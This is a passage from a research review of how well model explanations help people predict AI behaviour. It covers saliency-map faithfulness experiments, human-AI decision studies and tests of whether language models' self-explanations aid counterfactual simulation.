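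This can't be the whole explanation, because people with the clear model still did worse in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step. A notice that the layout was unusual removed the difference between clear models and black boxes for this apartment. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference shrank from about 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations and was no longer significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the clear models gave people too much information to notice the strange layout, but two weights and a constant are not much to take in. People may instead have found the price convincing because they could see how it was calculated, and the notice would have helped with that too.

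Showing people a model's weights doesn't always make the model easier to predict. People who saw all eight weights of the larger model had the highest average prediction error of any group, even though they could have used a calculator to work out the exact price it would predict.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested error detection directly. They showed 320 people photographs with an image network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. One group got no further help. Other groups also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation (a method that searches for the pixels that best support the label), or the three most similar training photographs from the class the network chose. The last group saw a placebo map that highlighted whatever stood out visually.

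The photographs came from ImageNet or from a set of 120 dog breeds. About a third of the labels were correct, a third were ordinary errors, and a third were errors the researchers caused by altering the image very slightly.

| Help beyond label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Placebo map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
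| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group did on dogs. People shown similar photographs scored significantly higher on ImageNet than those given Grad-CAM or the placebo, but on dogs, people given either similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation scored significantly lower than those given no explanation.

The similar photographs probably helped because they taught people about the labels. In one example, the network labeled a bee-eater a lorikeet. Lorikeets have a distinctive blue and orange pattern, so three photographs of them make the mistake easy to see, even for someone who doesn't know how the network works. A heatmap usually just highlights the bird, whether the label is right or wrong. With dogs, the three photographs often showed a breed almost identical to the real one, so they seemed to confirm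 the wrong label.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would score on unaltered photographs, with correct and incorrect labels in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence scored 80.8%, people who saw only the label and confidence scored 84.8%, and people who had the best type of heatmap scored 88.8%. The researchers attribute about half of the improvement over the rule to the heatmaps. But people beat the rule by roughly 6 to 8 points with each of the three heatmaps, including the placebo, so information about the network can't explain much of the benefit.

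On dogs, similar photographs went from among the worst kinds of help to the best, at 82.9%. Most labels are correct under normal conditions, so explanations that make people accept more labels will look useful.

### Better decisions, or just more agreement

The same problem arises whenever people make a decision with advice from a model. With two possible answers, let $q$ be the share of cases in which the model is right, $c$ how often people follow it when it is right, and $o$ how often they overrule it when it is wrong. Their accuracy is

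$$q\,c + (1 - q)\,o$$

An explanation that only makes people agree more raises $c$ and lowers $o$. If the model is right 75% of the time, a 4-point rise in $c$ adds 3 points to accuracy, and $o$ would have to fall by 12 points to cancel that gain.

Several experiments fit this pattern. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports that explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with very little net gain. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about incomes or exam results. Adding written explanations didn't significantly change people's accuracy (p = .44), but it made them follow the predictions more, whether right or wrong.

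In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice or overruled wrong advice in 61.8% of cases when they saw only the model's advice, and in 63.9% when they also saw explanations. The figure was 66.9% when they saw separate advice for each type of input as well. But the model was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by always following its advice.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People helped by AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so the meta-analysis is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, but it covers far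 more tasks.

The meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues tested whether a prediction task can identify the explanations that lead to better decisions. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the simulated AI's answer, and in the other, 102 people judged the meals' fat content themselves. The explanations either showed similar plates or listed ingredients.

| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredients |
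|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy when its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Nothing in the prediction test results suggested the 15-point difference in the last row. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because people have to study the AI's explanation to predict its output, but can judge a meal while barely looking at the explanation. In a smaller study, they asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions, and most preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction experiment. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

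The two tests conflict less than the paper's title, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, may suggest. Across all meals, the two explanations led to similarly accurate decisions, as well as equally accurate predictions. The 15-point difference comes from 65 people, each of whom saw only about three of the AI's errors with each kind of explanation. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Decisions were also more accurate with explanations than with the AI's recommendation alone (74% against 68%), though only 19 people saw the recommendation alone.

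### Is prediction the right test?

The best argument for requiring prediction is that some people have to judge a model before anyone uses it. A bank choosing a classifier or an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour has to anticipate what the model will do with untried inputs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this when they designed their experiments. They saw that the model added $350,000 per bathroom, predicted that it would overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and used that apartment as a test. To find the fault, they had to predict the model's output and know something about apartments.

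Prediction also tests whether an explanation contains information about the model, which better decisions don't show. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 points, but random heatmaps raised it by 7. People's impressions of how predictable a system is can't replace a prediction test either. In a 200-person experiment in *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), explanations changed how predictable a system felt but not how accurately people predicted it. When the system was made more random, people predicted it less accurately, but it felt no less predictable.

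Arora and colleagues found that people learned to manipulate BERT without getting better at predicting its output. But manipulating a model also involves prediction. Someone who deletes "My family" from a review to make it look genuine is predicting that the model's confidence will fall. It is therefore more reasonable to require only that an explanation help people predict something about the model that they couldn't predict before, even if it is just the direction of a change.

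The best argument against prediction is that people who act on a model's output usually have it in front of them. A doctor who can see a risk score doesn't need to guess it, and needs to know whether to believe it. Guo and colleagues build this into a formal measure. A decision task has an unknown state $s$, an action $a$ and a payoff $u(a, s)$, and the practical value of an explanation is the improvement it causes in people's average payoff:

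$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[u(a, s) \mid \text{explanation}] - \mathbb{E}[u(a, s) \mid \text{no explanation}]$$

Forward simulation is the special case in which the unknown state is the model's output. For a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy, the unknown state is whether the patient has the disease. An explanation could help with one of these tasks and be useless for the other.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can only help people use information they would otherwise miss, so researchers should first check how much room for improvement there is. In a second experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether product reviews were positive. They did this well without explanations, and none of the four types of explanation changed their accuracy by more than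 about 2 points. The proof assumes that the reasoner already knows how inputs, outputs and correct answers are related. Participants in a simulation study don't, so explanations can still teach them something about the model.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes two projects in which general-purpose explanations didn't help people do realistic tasks. Professional fraud analysts made no better decisions about real online purchases with LIME, SHAP or a third method than with the model's score alone. In a simplified version of matching papers to reviewers, explanations made people more confident but significantly worsened their choices. Highlighting the passages most relevant to the match helped, although it explained nothing about the model.

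Which argument matters more depends on whether people will see the model's output before they act. Auditors and developers often won't, so an explanation that doesn't improve their predictions of the output at all has failed. Doctors and fraud analysts usually will, so explanations for them should be tested on cases where the model is wrong. When the model is right, they can do well just by agreeing with it.

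## Whether more accurate explanations are better understood

An explanation can help someone predict what a model will do only if it is faithful to the model and the person understands what it shows. Most evaluations measure only faithfulness, on the assumption that people will understand a more faithful explanation better.

### Measuring faithfulness without people

One common measure is the deletion test that Colin and colleagues used. Another version of it removes the lowest-ranked parts of the input as well as the highest-ranked, and compares the effects on the model's confidence:

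$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(p_i^{\text{low}} - p_i^{\text{high}}\bigr)$$

Here $p_i^{\text{high}}$ is the model's confidence without the $i$ highest-ranked parts, and $p_i^{\text{low}}$ is its confidence without the $i$ lowest-ranked. Suppose a model is 95% confident about a time series. If its confidence drops to 50% without the ten highest-ranked points but only to 90% without the ten lowest-ranked, that step contributes the difference, 0.40. A negative score means the model depended more on the parts that the map ranked low.

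The other approach is to create data in which one known feature determines the class, then measure how much of the highlighting overlaps with that feature. This assumes that the model relies on the whole feature. If the feature is a raised stretch, a network might use only the points where it begins and ends, and a map that marked just those points would be faithful but score badly.

Overlap and the deletion test can disagree. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) applied both to simulated series whose classes differed in the height or length of one feature. Overlap was better for the class with the taller or longer feature in seven of eight datasets, but the deletion test favoured the other class in six of the eight. The correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across datasets and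 classes.

Neither measure involves a person, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that anyone understands the map. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared seven such metrics with the performance of 166 people, mostly graduates in information technology. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants studied three photographs with attribution maps, then estimated how often a network classified that kind of object correctly. Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven metrics, including deletion. But people who saw Grad-CAM maps made the most accurate estimates, off by 18 points on average, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME.

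As with Colin and colleagues' results, this doesn't show that faithfulness is irrelevant, because the maps also looked different. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clear photograph, LIME's photograph was faint, and Guided Backpropagation's maps had no photograph behind them. Kares and colleagues also analysed each method separately, and found that better deletion scores went with better estimates for two of the three. But each analysis covers only 12 kinds of object, so one or two unusual kinds could have produced the result.

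### Changing only the faithfulness

In their 2026 experiment, Baer and colleagues varied a map's faithfulness while keeping its appearance the same. They generated curves of 200 points by adding a 30-point peak or valley at a random position to a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance. An added peak made the curve Class A, and an added valley made it Class B. The random walk produced bumps of about the same size, so people couldn't easily tell which bump decided the class. The "AI" that participants had to predict was a rule that returned the class of the added peak or valley, not a trained model.

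Each curve had a heatmap over it. For one group, the heatmap marked the added feature, with some noise to make it look like the output of a real attribution method. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting left or right until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature. Even at 55%, the highlighting included the feature's midpoint, so a person who knew what to look for could have found it somewhat useful.

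Participants could see the heatmaps during the test. In many forward-simulation studies this would reveal the answers, but these heatmaps marked peaks and valleys in the same way, and the feature's position was unrelated to its class, so someone who saw only the heatmap would be right half the time. To do better, people had to look at the highlighted part of the curve and know that a peak meant Class A. They also needed the heatmap, because without it even someone who knew the rule would often not know which peak or valley determined the class. The test therefore measures whether people can use a heatmap to predict an output, not whether they learned something they could apply without one, as participants had to do in the husky experiment.

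The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. Each made 20 practice predictions with feedback and 20 test predictions without it. Baer and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis.

| Overlap with the feature | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 |
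| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 |

### Two tests for each comparison

To tell a missing effect from one that the study was too small to detect, Baer and colleagues ran two one-sided tests on each comparison. If $d$ is the mean accuracy with the less faithful maps minus the mean with the more faithful ones, and $SE$ is its standard error, the tests use

$$t_0 = \frac{d}{SE}, \qquad t_\Delta = \frac{d + 0.10}{SE}$$

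A strongly negative $t_0$ shows that accuracy fell. In the second test, a non-inferiority test, a strongly positive $t_\Delta$ rules out a fall of 10 points or more, which is at least two extra errors in 20 predictions. If neither test is significant, the comparison is inconclusive.

| Comparison | Difference in points (95% interval) | p, any fall | p, fall smaller than 10 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
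| 85% against 100% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | .059 | .206 | inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | < .001 | .886 | lower |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | < .001 | .956 | lower |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 (−14.2 to −1.9) | .006 | .267 | lower |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 (−7.0 to 3.2) | .232 | .001 | no meaningful difference |

So faithfulness matters when everything else about a map stays the same. This is the clearest evidence that the weak correlations in earlier studies are not a reason to ignore it.

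The comparison in the first row matters most in practice, since real attribution methods may well differ by about this much, but its result is inconclusive. The data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points. Baer and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points, but scores in the 100% group varied much more. If the true loss is 6.6 points, they would have needed about 125 people per group, instead of 51, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

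Baer and colleagues think the results suggest a threshold, somewhere between 100% and 70% explanation accuracy, below which further errors make no difference. The evidence for this is weak. People's accuracy fell by similar amounts when explanation accuracy dropped from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70%, which is consistent with a steady decline. It then stopped falling at 54.4%, but it could hardly have fallen further, because guessing would give 50%. For the same reason, the non-inferiority result in the last row isn't very informative, since a 10-point fall from there would have put people well below chance.

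### People who learned the rule and people who guessed

The 69% average with fully faithful maps combines two clusters of scores, one high and one near chance. Twenty-three of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, which someone guessing would have only a 0.6% chance of doing. The other 28 did worse, many of them close to chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right, and scores varied only slightly more than they would from guessing. Less faithful maps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone a little less accurate.

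More than half of the group fell short of 16 even though the maps were entirely correct and the rule was simple. For these people, the second link failed. Baer and colleagues couldn't establish why, but answers to a question after the test provide one clue. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the heatmap and not the curve beneath it. Six of them had fully faithful maps.

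People can also misread a saliency map whose scores are faithful to the model. Schuff (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, asked crowdworkers how important the highlighted words in a text looked to them. Their answers depended on features of the text and the display as well as on the importance scores. Correcting the colours for this bias, or replacing them with bar charts, reduced some of the distortion.

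### Predicting without being able to state the rule

Baer and colleagues also used the answers about the AI's pattern to check whether people who predicted well knew the rule. Two coders counted an answer as correct if it mentioned local peaks or valleys. With fully faithful maps, only 14 of 51 people gave a correct answer. The number was 17 of 51 at 85% overlap, 4 of 50 at 70% and 2 of 48 at 55%. For the 100% group, the published figures give this breakdown:

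| Answer about the AI's pattern | At least 16 of 20 right | Fewer than 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks or valleys | 12 | 2 |
| Another pattern | 9 | 22 |
| No pattern | 2 | 4 |

Almost everyone who could state the rule predicted well, but 11 of the 23 good predictors didn't state it. Those 11 can't all have been lucky, so at least some had a method that worked. They may have learned to associate certain shapes with a class without identifying what the shapes had in common. Some may also have known the rule but described it badly, since an abstract curve is hard to describe in a sentence or two. The two coders initially disagreed about 27 of the 200 answers. We should therefore treat 12 in 23 as a rough minimum for how many good predictors knew the rule.

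This supports Speith and colleagues' distinction between predicting and explaining. Someone who scores well on forward simulation may still be unable to tell an auditor what the model relies on, or to notice when their method of prediction fails on a new kind of input.

People who knew the rule didn't always predict well, either. At 85% overlap, only 8 of the 17 people who stated the rule got at least 16 predictions right, compared with 12 of 14 at 100%. These groups are small, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. A plausible explanation is that when the highlighting is slightly off, someone who knows that peaks matter can still pick the wrong bump. If so, a small loss of faithfulness may do more harm when people apply a rule than when they learn it.

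### What the experiment leaves open

Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment had no baseline without explanations. It shows that fully faithful maps worked better than maps with 70% overlap, but not how much any of the maps helped. People whose maps had 55% overlap may have scored near chance because the maps were too poor to learn from, or because the maps drew attention away from the right part of the curve. If people without maps had scored 60%, for example, the least faithful maps would have been harmful.

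The lack of a real model also limits the results. Besides shifting the highlighting to one side, real attribution methods can scatter it over irrelevant points or miss the same kind of feature every time, and people might cope with these errors better or worse than with a shift. It is unclear where existing methods fall on this scale. When Baer and colleagues tested three methods on simulated series in 2025, none scored above 0.75 for overlap in any condition, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Those scores can't be converted into the percentages used in the 2026 experiment, but they suggest that fully faithful maps are uncommon even for simple data.

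The simulated AI was also never wrong, so a map that accurately showed what the AI relied on also showed what mattered for the task. A real model can rely on features that are irrelevant to the task. If a husky classifier relies on snow, a faithful map highlights the snow, and people may find that harder to accept than a less faithful map that highlights the dog.

### A map designed to indicate the answer

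In an earlier study, *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) examined the second link by making the maps as informative as possible. They recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience and excluded one. The other 42 did two tasks involving networks that detected trains and buses in photographs.

In the model selection task, participants chose which of two networks was more likely to classify a new photograph correctly. One network was trained on mislabelled data, so it responded to cars, vans and trucks instead of the intended objects. In the counterfactual task, participants saw one network's output for a photograph and predicted whether blurring part of the image would change that output.

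Participants saw either SmoothGrad maps, Grad-CAM maps, "oracle" maps or no maps. The researchers drew the oracle maps according to simple rules, such as highlighting a vehicle when a network detected a train or bus. In model selection, the difference between the two networks' oracle maps always indicated the right answer. In the counterfactual task, the oracle maps gave only a general picture of how the network behaved. Some groups saw maps only during training, and others also saw them during the test.

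| Maps | Model selection | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, also during the test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, also during the test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, also during the test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the group without maps after correction for multiple comparisons. But each group had only five to seven people, so the study could easily have missed a gain of 20 points. The paper's confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they match what one would calculate if every answer had come from a different person.

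It is more informative to compare the oracle group's 75.6% with the 100% that its maps made possible. The maps revealed the answers, yet participants still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. An explanation that reveals the output doesn't guarantee a high score, because people first have to work out how to read it. Participants using Rawshan and colleagues' attribution charts only had to see which side had the longer bars, while those using the oracle maps had to discover the researchers' rules from 32 examples. The oracle group's descriptions of the networks varied widely. One person concluded that a network looked for "any coherent object", and another that it used "things that have smooth lines".

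Explanations helped people describe the models only when they were oracle maps, and only in model selection, although Im and colleagues draw this conclusion more generally. In that task, 42% of people with oracle maps mentioned that one network responded to other vehicles, compared with 17% of those without maps. In the counterfactual task, people with maps did worse than those without. The most useful pattern there was that blurring never turned a "no train or bus" output into a detection. Five of the six people without maps noticed this, but only four of the 12 with oracle maps and three of the 24 with real attribution maps did. Although the groups were small, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ .005). The maps seem to have drawn attention to details of individual photographs and away from a pattern that was visible in the outputs.

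### Feeling that one understands

Like Hase and Bansal, Baer and colleagues compared people's own ratings with their accuracy. After the test, they asked participants whether they understood how the AI worked. Of those shown fully faithful maps, 59% said they did. The figure was 40% for people shown maps with 70% overlap and 37% for those shown maps with 55% overlap, although the last two groups had predicted at close to chance.

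They also correlated accuracy with five ratings, including how helpful and how complete the explanations seemed. The correlations were between .28 and .43 in the 100% group, but most were near zero in the other groups. Baer and colleagues infer that ratings may be informative only when explanations are fully correct.

This may be partly a statistical effect. In the 70% and 55% groups, luck alone would produce about three quarters of the variation in scores over 20 guesses, and ratings can't predict that part. The 85% group is better evidence, because its members differed in ability and most of the correlations were still close to zero. But with about 50 people per group, the difference between a correlation of .35 and one of .05 could be due to chance.

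Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied how people's sense that they understand a model changes when they have to use that understanding. Psychologists had found that people think they know how a crossbow or a tide works until they try to explain it, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The researchers showed 16 loan applications to people without technical training, 40 of them supervised and 107 of them crowdworkers. Each application came with a model's prediction of the risk of default and shading based on SHAP scores. Participants rated their understanding of the model lower after the researchers had tested that understanding.

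The researchers suggest that people may mistake knowing which columns a model uses for knowing how it combines them. A study that collects ratings straight after showing explanations is therefore likely to overstate how much people have understood. Making predictions doesn't always correct the impression. Baer and colleagues' participants gave their ratings after 20 test predictions, but nobody had told them which were wrong.

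## Whether language models' explanations of themselves help prediction

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the people who saw fully faithful heatmaps never learned to predict well from them. A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read. But the explanation is more text from the same model, and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

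Researchers usually test these self-explanations with counterfactual simulation. The simulator reads a question and the model's answer and explanation, then predicts the model's answer to an altered question. In one item from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the model is first asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. It answers no, because Oscars have a different shape and weight and the game would damage them. The altered question is whether they could replace the pins if they were modified to match standard pins in size, shape and weight. This removes the objection about shape and weight but not the one about damage, so even a careful reader could predict the wrong answer.

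### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced this test for free-form explanations. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about ten altered questions for each explanation of a yes-or-no answer. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. They could use common sense, but if the explanation implied nothing about a question, it didn't count. Let $C^*$ be the set of questions that remain, $h_e(x')$ the answer people inferred from explanation $e$, and $f(x')$ the model's actual answer. Then

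$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\bigl[h_e(x') = f(x')\bigr], \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \operatorname*{avg}_{x' \neq x''}\,\alpha(x', x'')$$

where $\alpha$ measures how similar two questions in $C^*$ are, for example by the words they share. Precision is the share of inferred answers that match the model's answers. Generality is higher when an explanation applies to more varied questions.

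An explanation can be sensible but imprecise, leading readers to predict the model's other answers wrongly. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that people in a Muslim-majority country rarely eat pork. Readers would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Explanations that the models wrote before answering (chain of thought) were about as precise as those they wrote afterwards.

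These figures come from 2023 models, and they don't measure explanation gain because nobody made predictions without explanations. Chen and colleagues checked that the test could detect bad explanations. When they made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%. But a false argument misleads readers about the topic as well as the model, so this check can't show whether information about the topic or about the model produced the 83%.

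They also found almost no correlation (about 0.02) between an explanation's precision and how plausible people found it. They concluded that training models to write explanations people like may not make the models easier to predict. That conclusion is reasonable, but they measured each explanation's precision on only a handful of questions, and the resulting noise could hide a modest correlation.

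In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to longer outputs, whose exact wording nobody could predict. They split each explanation into small units, such as "key event", and counted how many appeared in the model's output for a new input. For news summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 and generality was about 0.5. For medical advice, precision was 0.51 to 0.59 and generality was 0.20 to 0.26.

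Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. Part of the difference in generality comes from how they prompted the models, since they requested abstract explanations of the summaries and specific explanations of the medical advice. GPT-4 Turbo also split the medical explanations correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 96% for the summaries. Almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so high precision doesn't show that readers learned anything about this particular model. Limpijankit and colleagues say the explanations helped people predict the summaries better, but they had no baseline for comparison.

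### Small gains for people and large gains for model judges

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which Hong and Roth published in January 2026, includes the missing baseline of predictions made without explanations. They altered StrategyQA questions in seven ways. Three methods each used a different language model to write new questions, and the other four made specific edits, such as changing "all" to "some" or adding an imaginary condition. Two language models and a group of people made predictions first without explanations and then with them.

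On average across the explained models and question types, the weaker model judge (GPT-3.5 Turbo) gained about 30 points from chain-of-thought explanations and 32 from explanations written afterwards. The stronger judge (GPT-4.1) gained 15 and 16.

Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of 50 questions, seven versions of each. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations. With 100 predictions for each type of question, that is about 14 more correct answers out of 700. If 20% of the predictions changed between right and wrong, the 95% interval would be about ±3.3 points, even before correcting for clustering. The paper's claim that explanations consistently improve people's accuracy is therefore too strong.

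Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants became more confident for a bad reason. One noted that the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

The fixed order makes the 2-point gain even harder to interpret. As in Hase and Bansal's study, no group repeated the items without explanations, so practice or fatigue could have affected the second round. The written guidelines also described the explanation as the model's reasoning for the altered question, when it explained the model's answer to the original question, so some people may have copied the explanation's final answer.

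The judges' scores aren't directly comparable with the human scores. Judges could decline to predict, which counted as an error, but people had to guess. Explanations made the judges decline less often, so their scores would have risen even if they had tossed a coin on the extra questions. If we give the judges half a point for every question they declined, the stronger judge's average gain falls from 15 points to about 7.5, and the weaker judge's from 31 to about 15. (These are approximations, because a few of the published accuracies are higher than the share of questions the judge answered, which is impossible.)

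The judges still gained more than people did. On the items both groups saw, the judges' predictions matched people's only 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with explanations, compared with about 50% by chance. The judges' large gains are therefore weak evidence that self-explanations help people.

### Attributions put into words

A model's own explanation of its answer is also an alternative to the attribution methods from earlier sections. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two by turning attribution scores into sentences such as "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'." Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A judge, GPT-5 mini, then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how many percentage points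 each type of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Influential sentence and word together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
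| Model's explanation after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Chain of thought did best, but the judge may have been learning about the passage instead of the model. According to the paper, the judge saw the passage, but the prompts in the appendix contain only the questions, the model's answer and the explanation. One example suggests that the judge did not see the passage. The question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and without an explanation the judge predicted that the model would answer 1890. The passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. The chain of thought included this information, and with it the judge correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable.

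If the judge could not see the passage, any sentence quoted from it could help. Even randomly chosen sentences raised exact matches for Llama by 4.5 points. Sentences chosen by the attribution method helped much more, but a sentence that answers one question about a passage may also help answer another, regardless of how the model used it. A fairer control would quote the sentence that contains the correct answer, chosen without using the model.

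The gains also depend heavily on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from Llama's most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from its chain of thought was still 17.9. Adding the most influential word to that sentence roughly halved GPT-5 mini's gain on Llama, although it removed no information. So some of the differences in the table probably reflect how the judge responds to wording.

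### Borrowing another model's explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger test with better controls. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes-or-no judgements about short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. For most of the altered inputs, they used real records that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids the strange cases that automatic edits can produce. The simulators were five language models, four of them among the 18, and no humans took part.

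Mayne and colleagues divide the explanation gain by the largest gain possible. If $A_0$ is accuracy without explanations and $A_E$ is accuracy with them, their score is

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_E - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the gap to perfect prediction that explanations close. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1% with explanations, an NSG of about 35%. Across the 18 models, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. Perfect prediction wasn't always possible, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. This limited the highest possible NSG to about 78% for Qwen3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, and both models scored about 35%.

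The averages also hide some failures. On moral dilemmas, average NSG was only 6%, and Gemma 3 12B's explanations made its answers harder to predict (−30%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained information specific to the model being explained. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that gave the same answer. The table shows NSG for the model's own explanations and for the replacements.

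| Model family | Own explanation | Borrowed explanation | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predict its answers more than other models' explanations did. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged self-knowledge. But the advantage was only about 0.5 to 1.2 points of accuracy. About nine tenths of the gain from explanations remained when the explanation came from a different model, which was explaining its own answer and had no information about the model being predicted.

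Hong and Roth found almost the same proportion in their June study. A model's own chain of thought raised the judge's exact matches by 21.5 points on average, and another model's raised them by 19.6. The model's own chain of thought helped most for all three models, but in one case by only 0.4 points.

Borrowed explanations can work well for three possible reasons. Models trained on similar text may use similar criteria, so that a borrowed explanation is partly true of the explained model too. The simulator may also learn something about the topic. Finally, any argument for the original answer may make the simulator more likely to predict that answer again. Qwen3 32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases where the explained model kept its answer, compared with 20.4% when it saw explanations. If the models kept their answers about two thirds of the time, this drop alone would add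 about 12 points to accuracy, which is Qwen's entire gain. Testing a placebo that firmly repeats the answer without giving reasons would show how much of the gain comes from this pull toward the original answer.

### Knowledge of the topic and knowledge of the model

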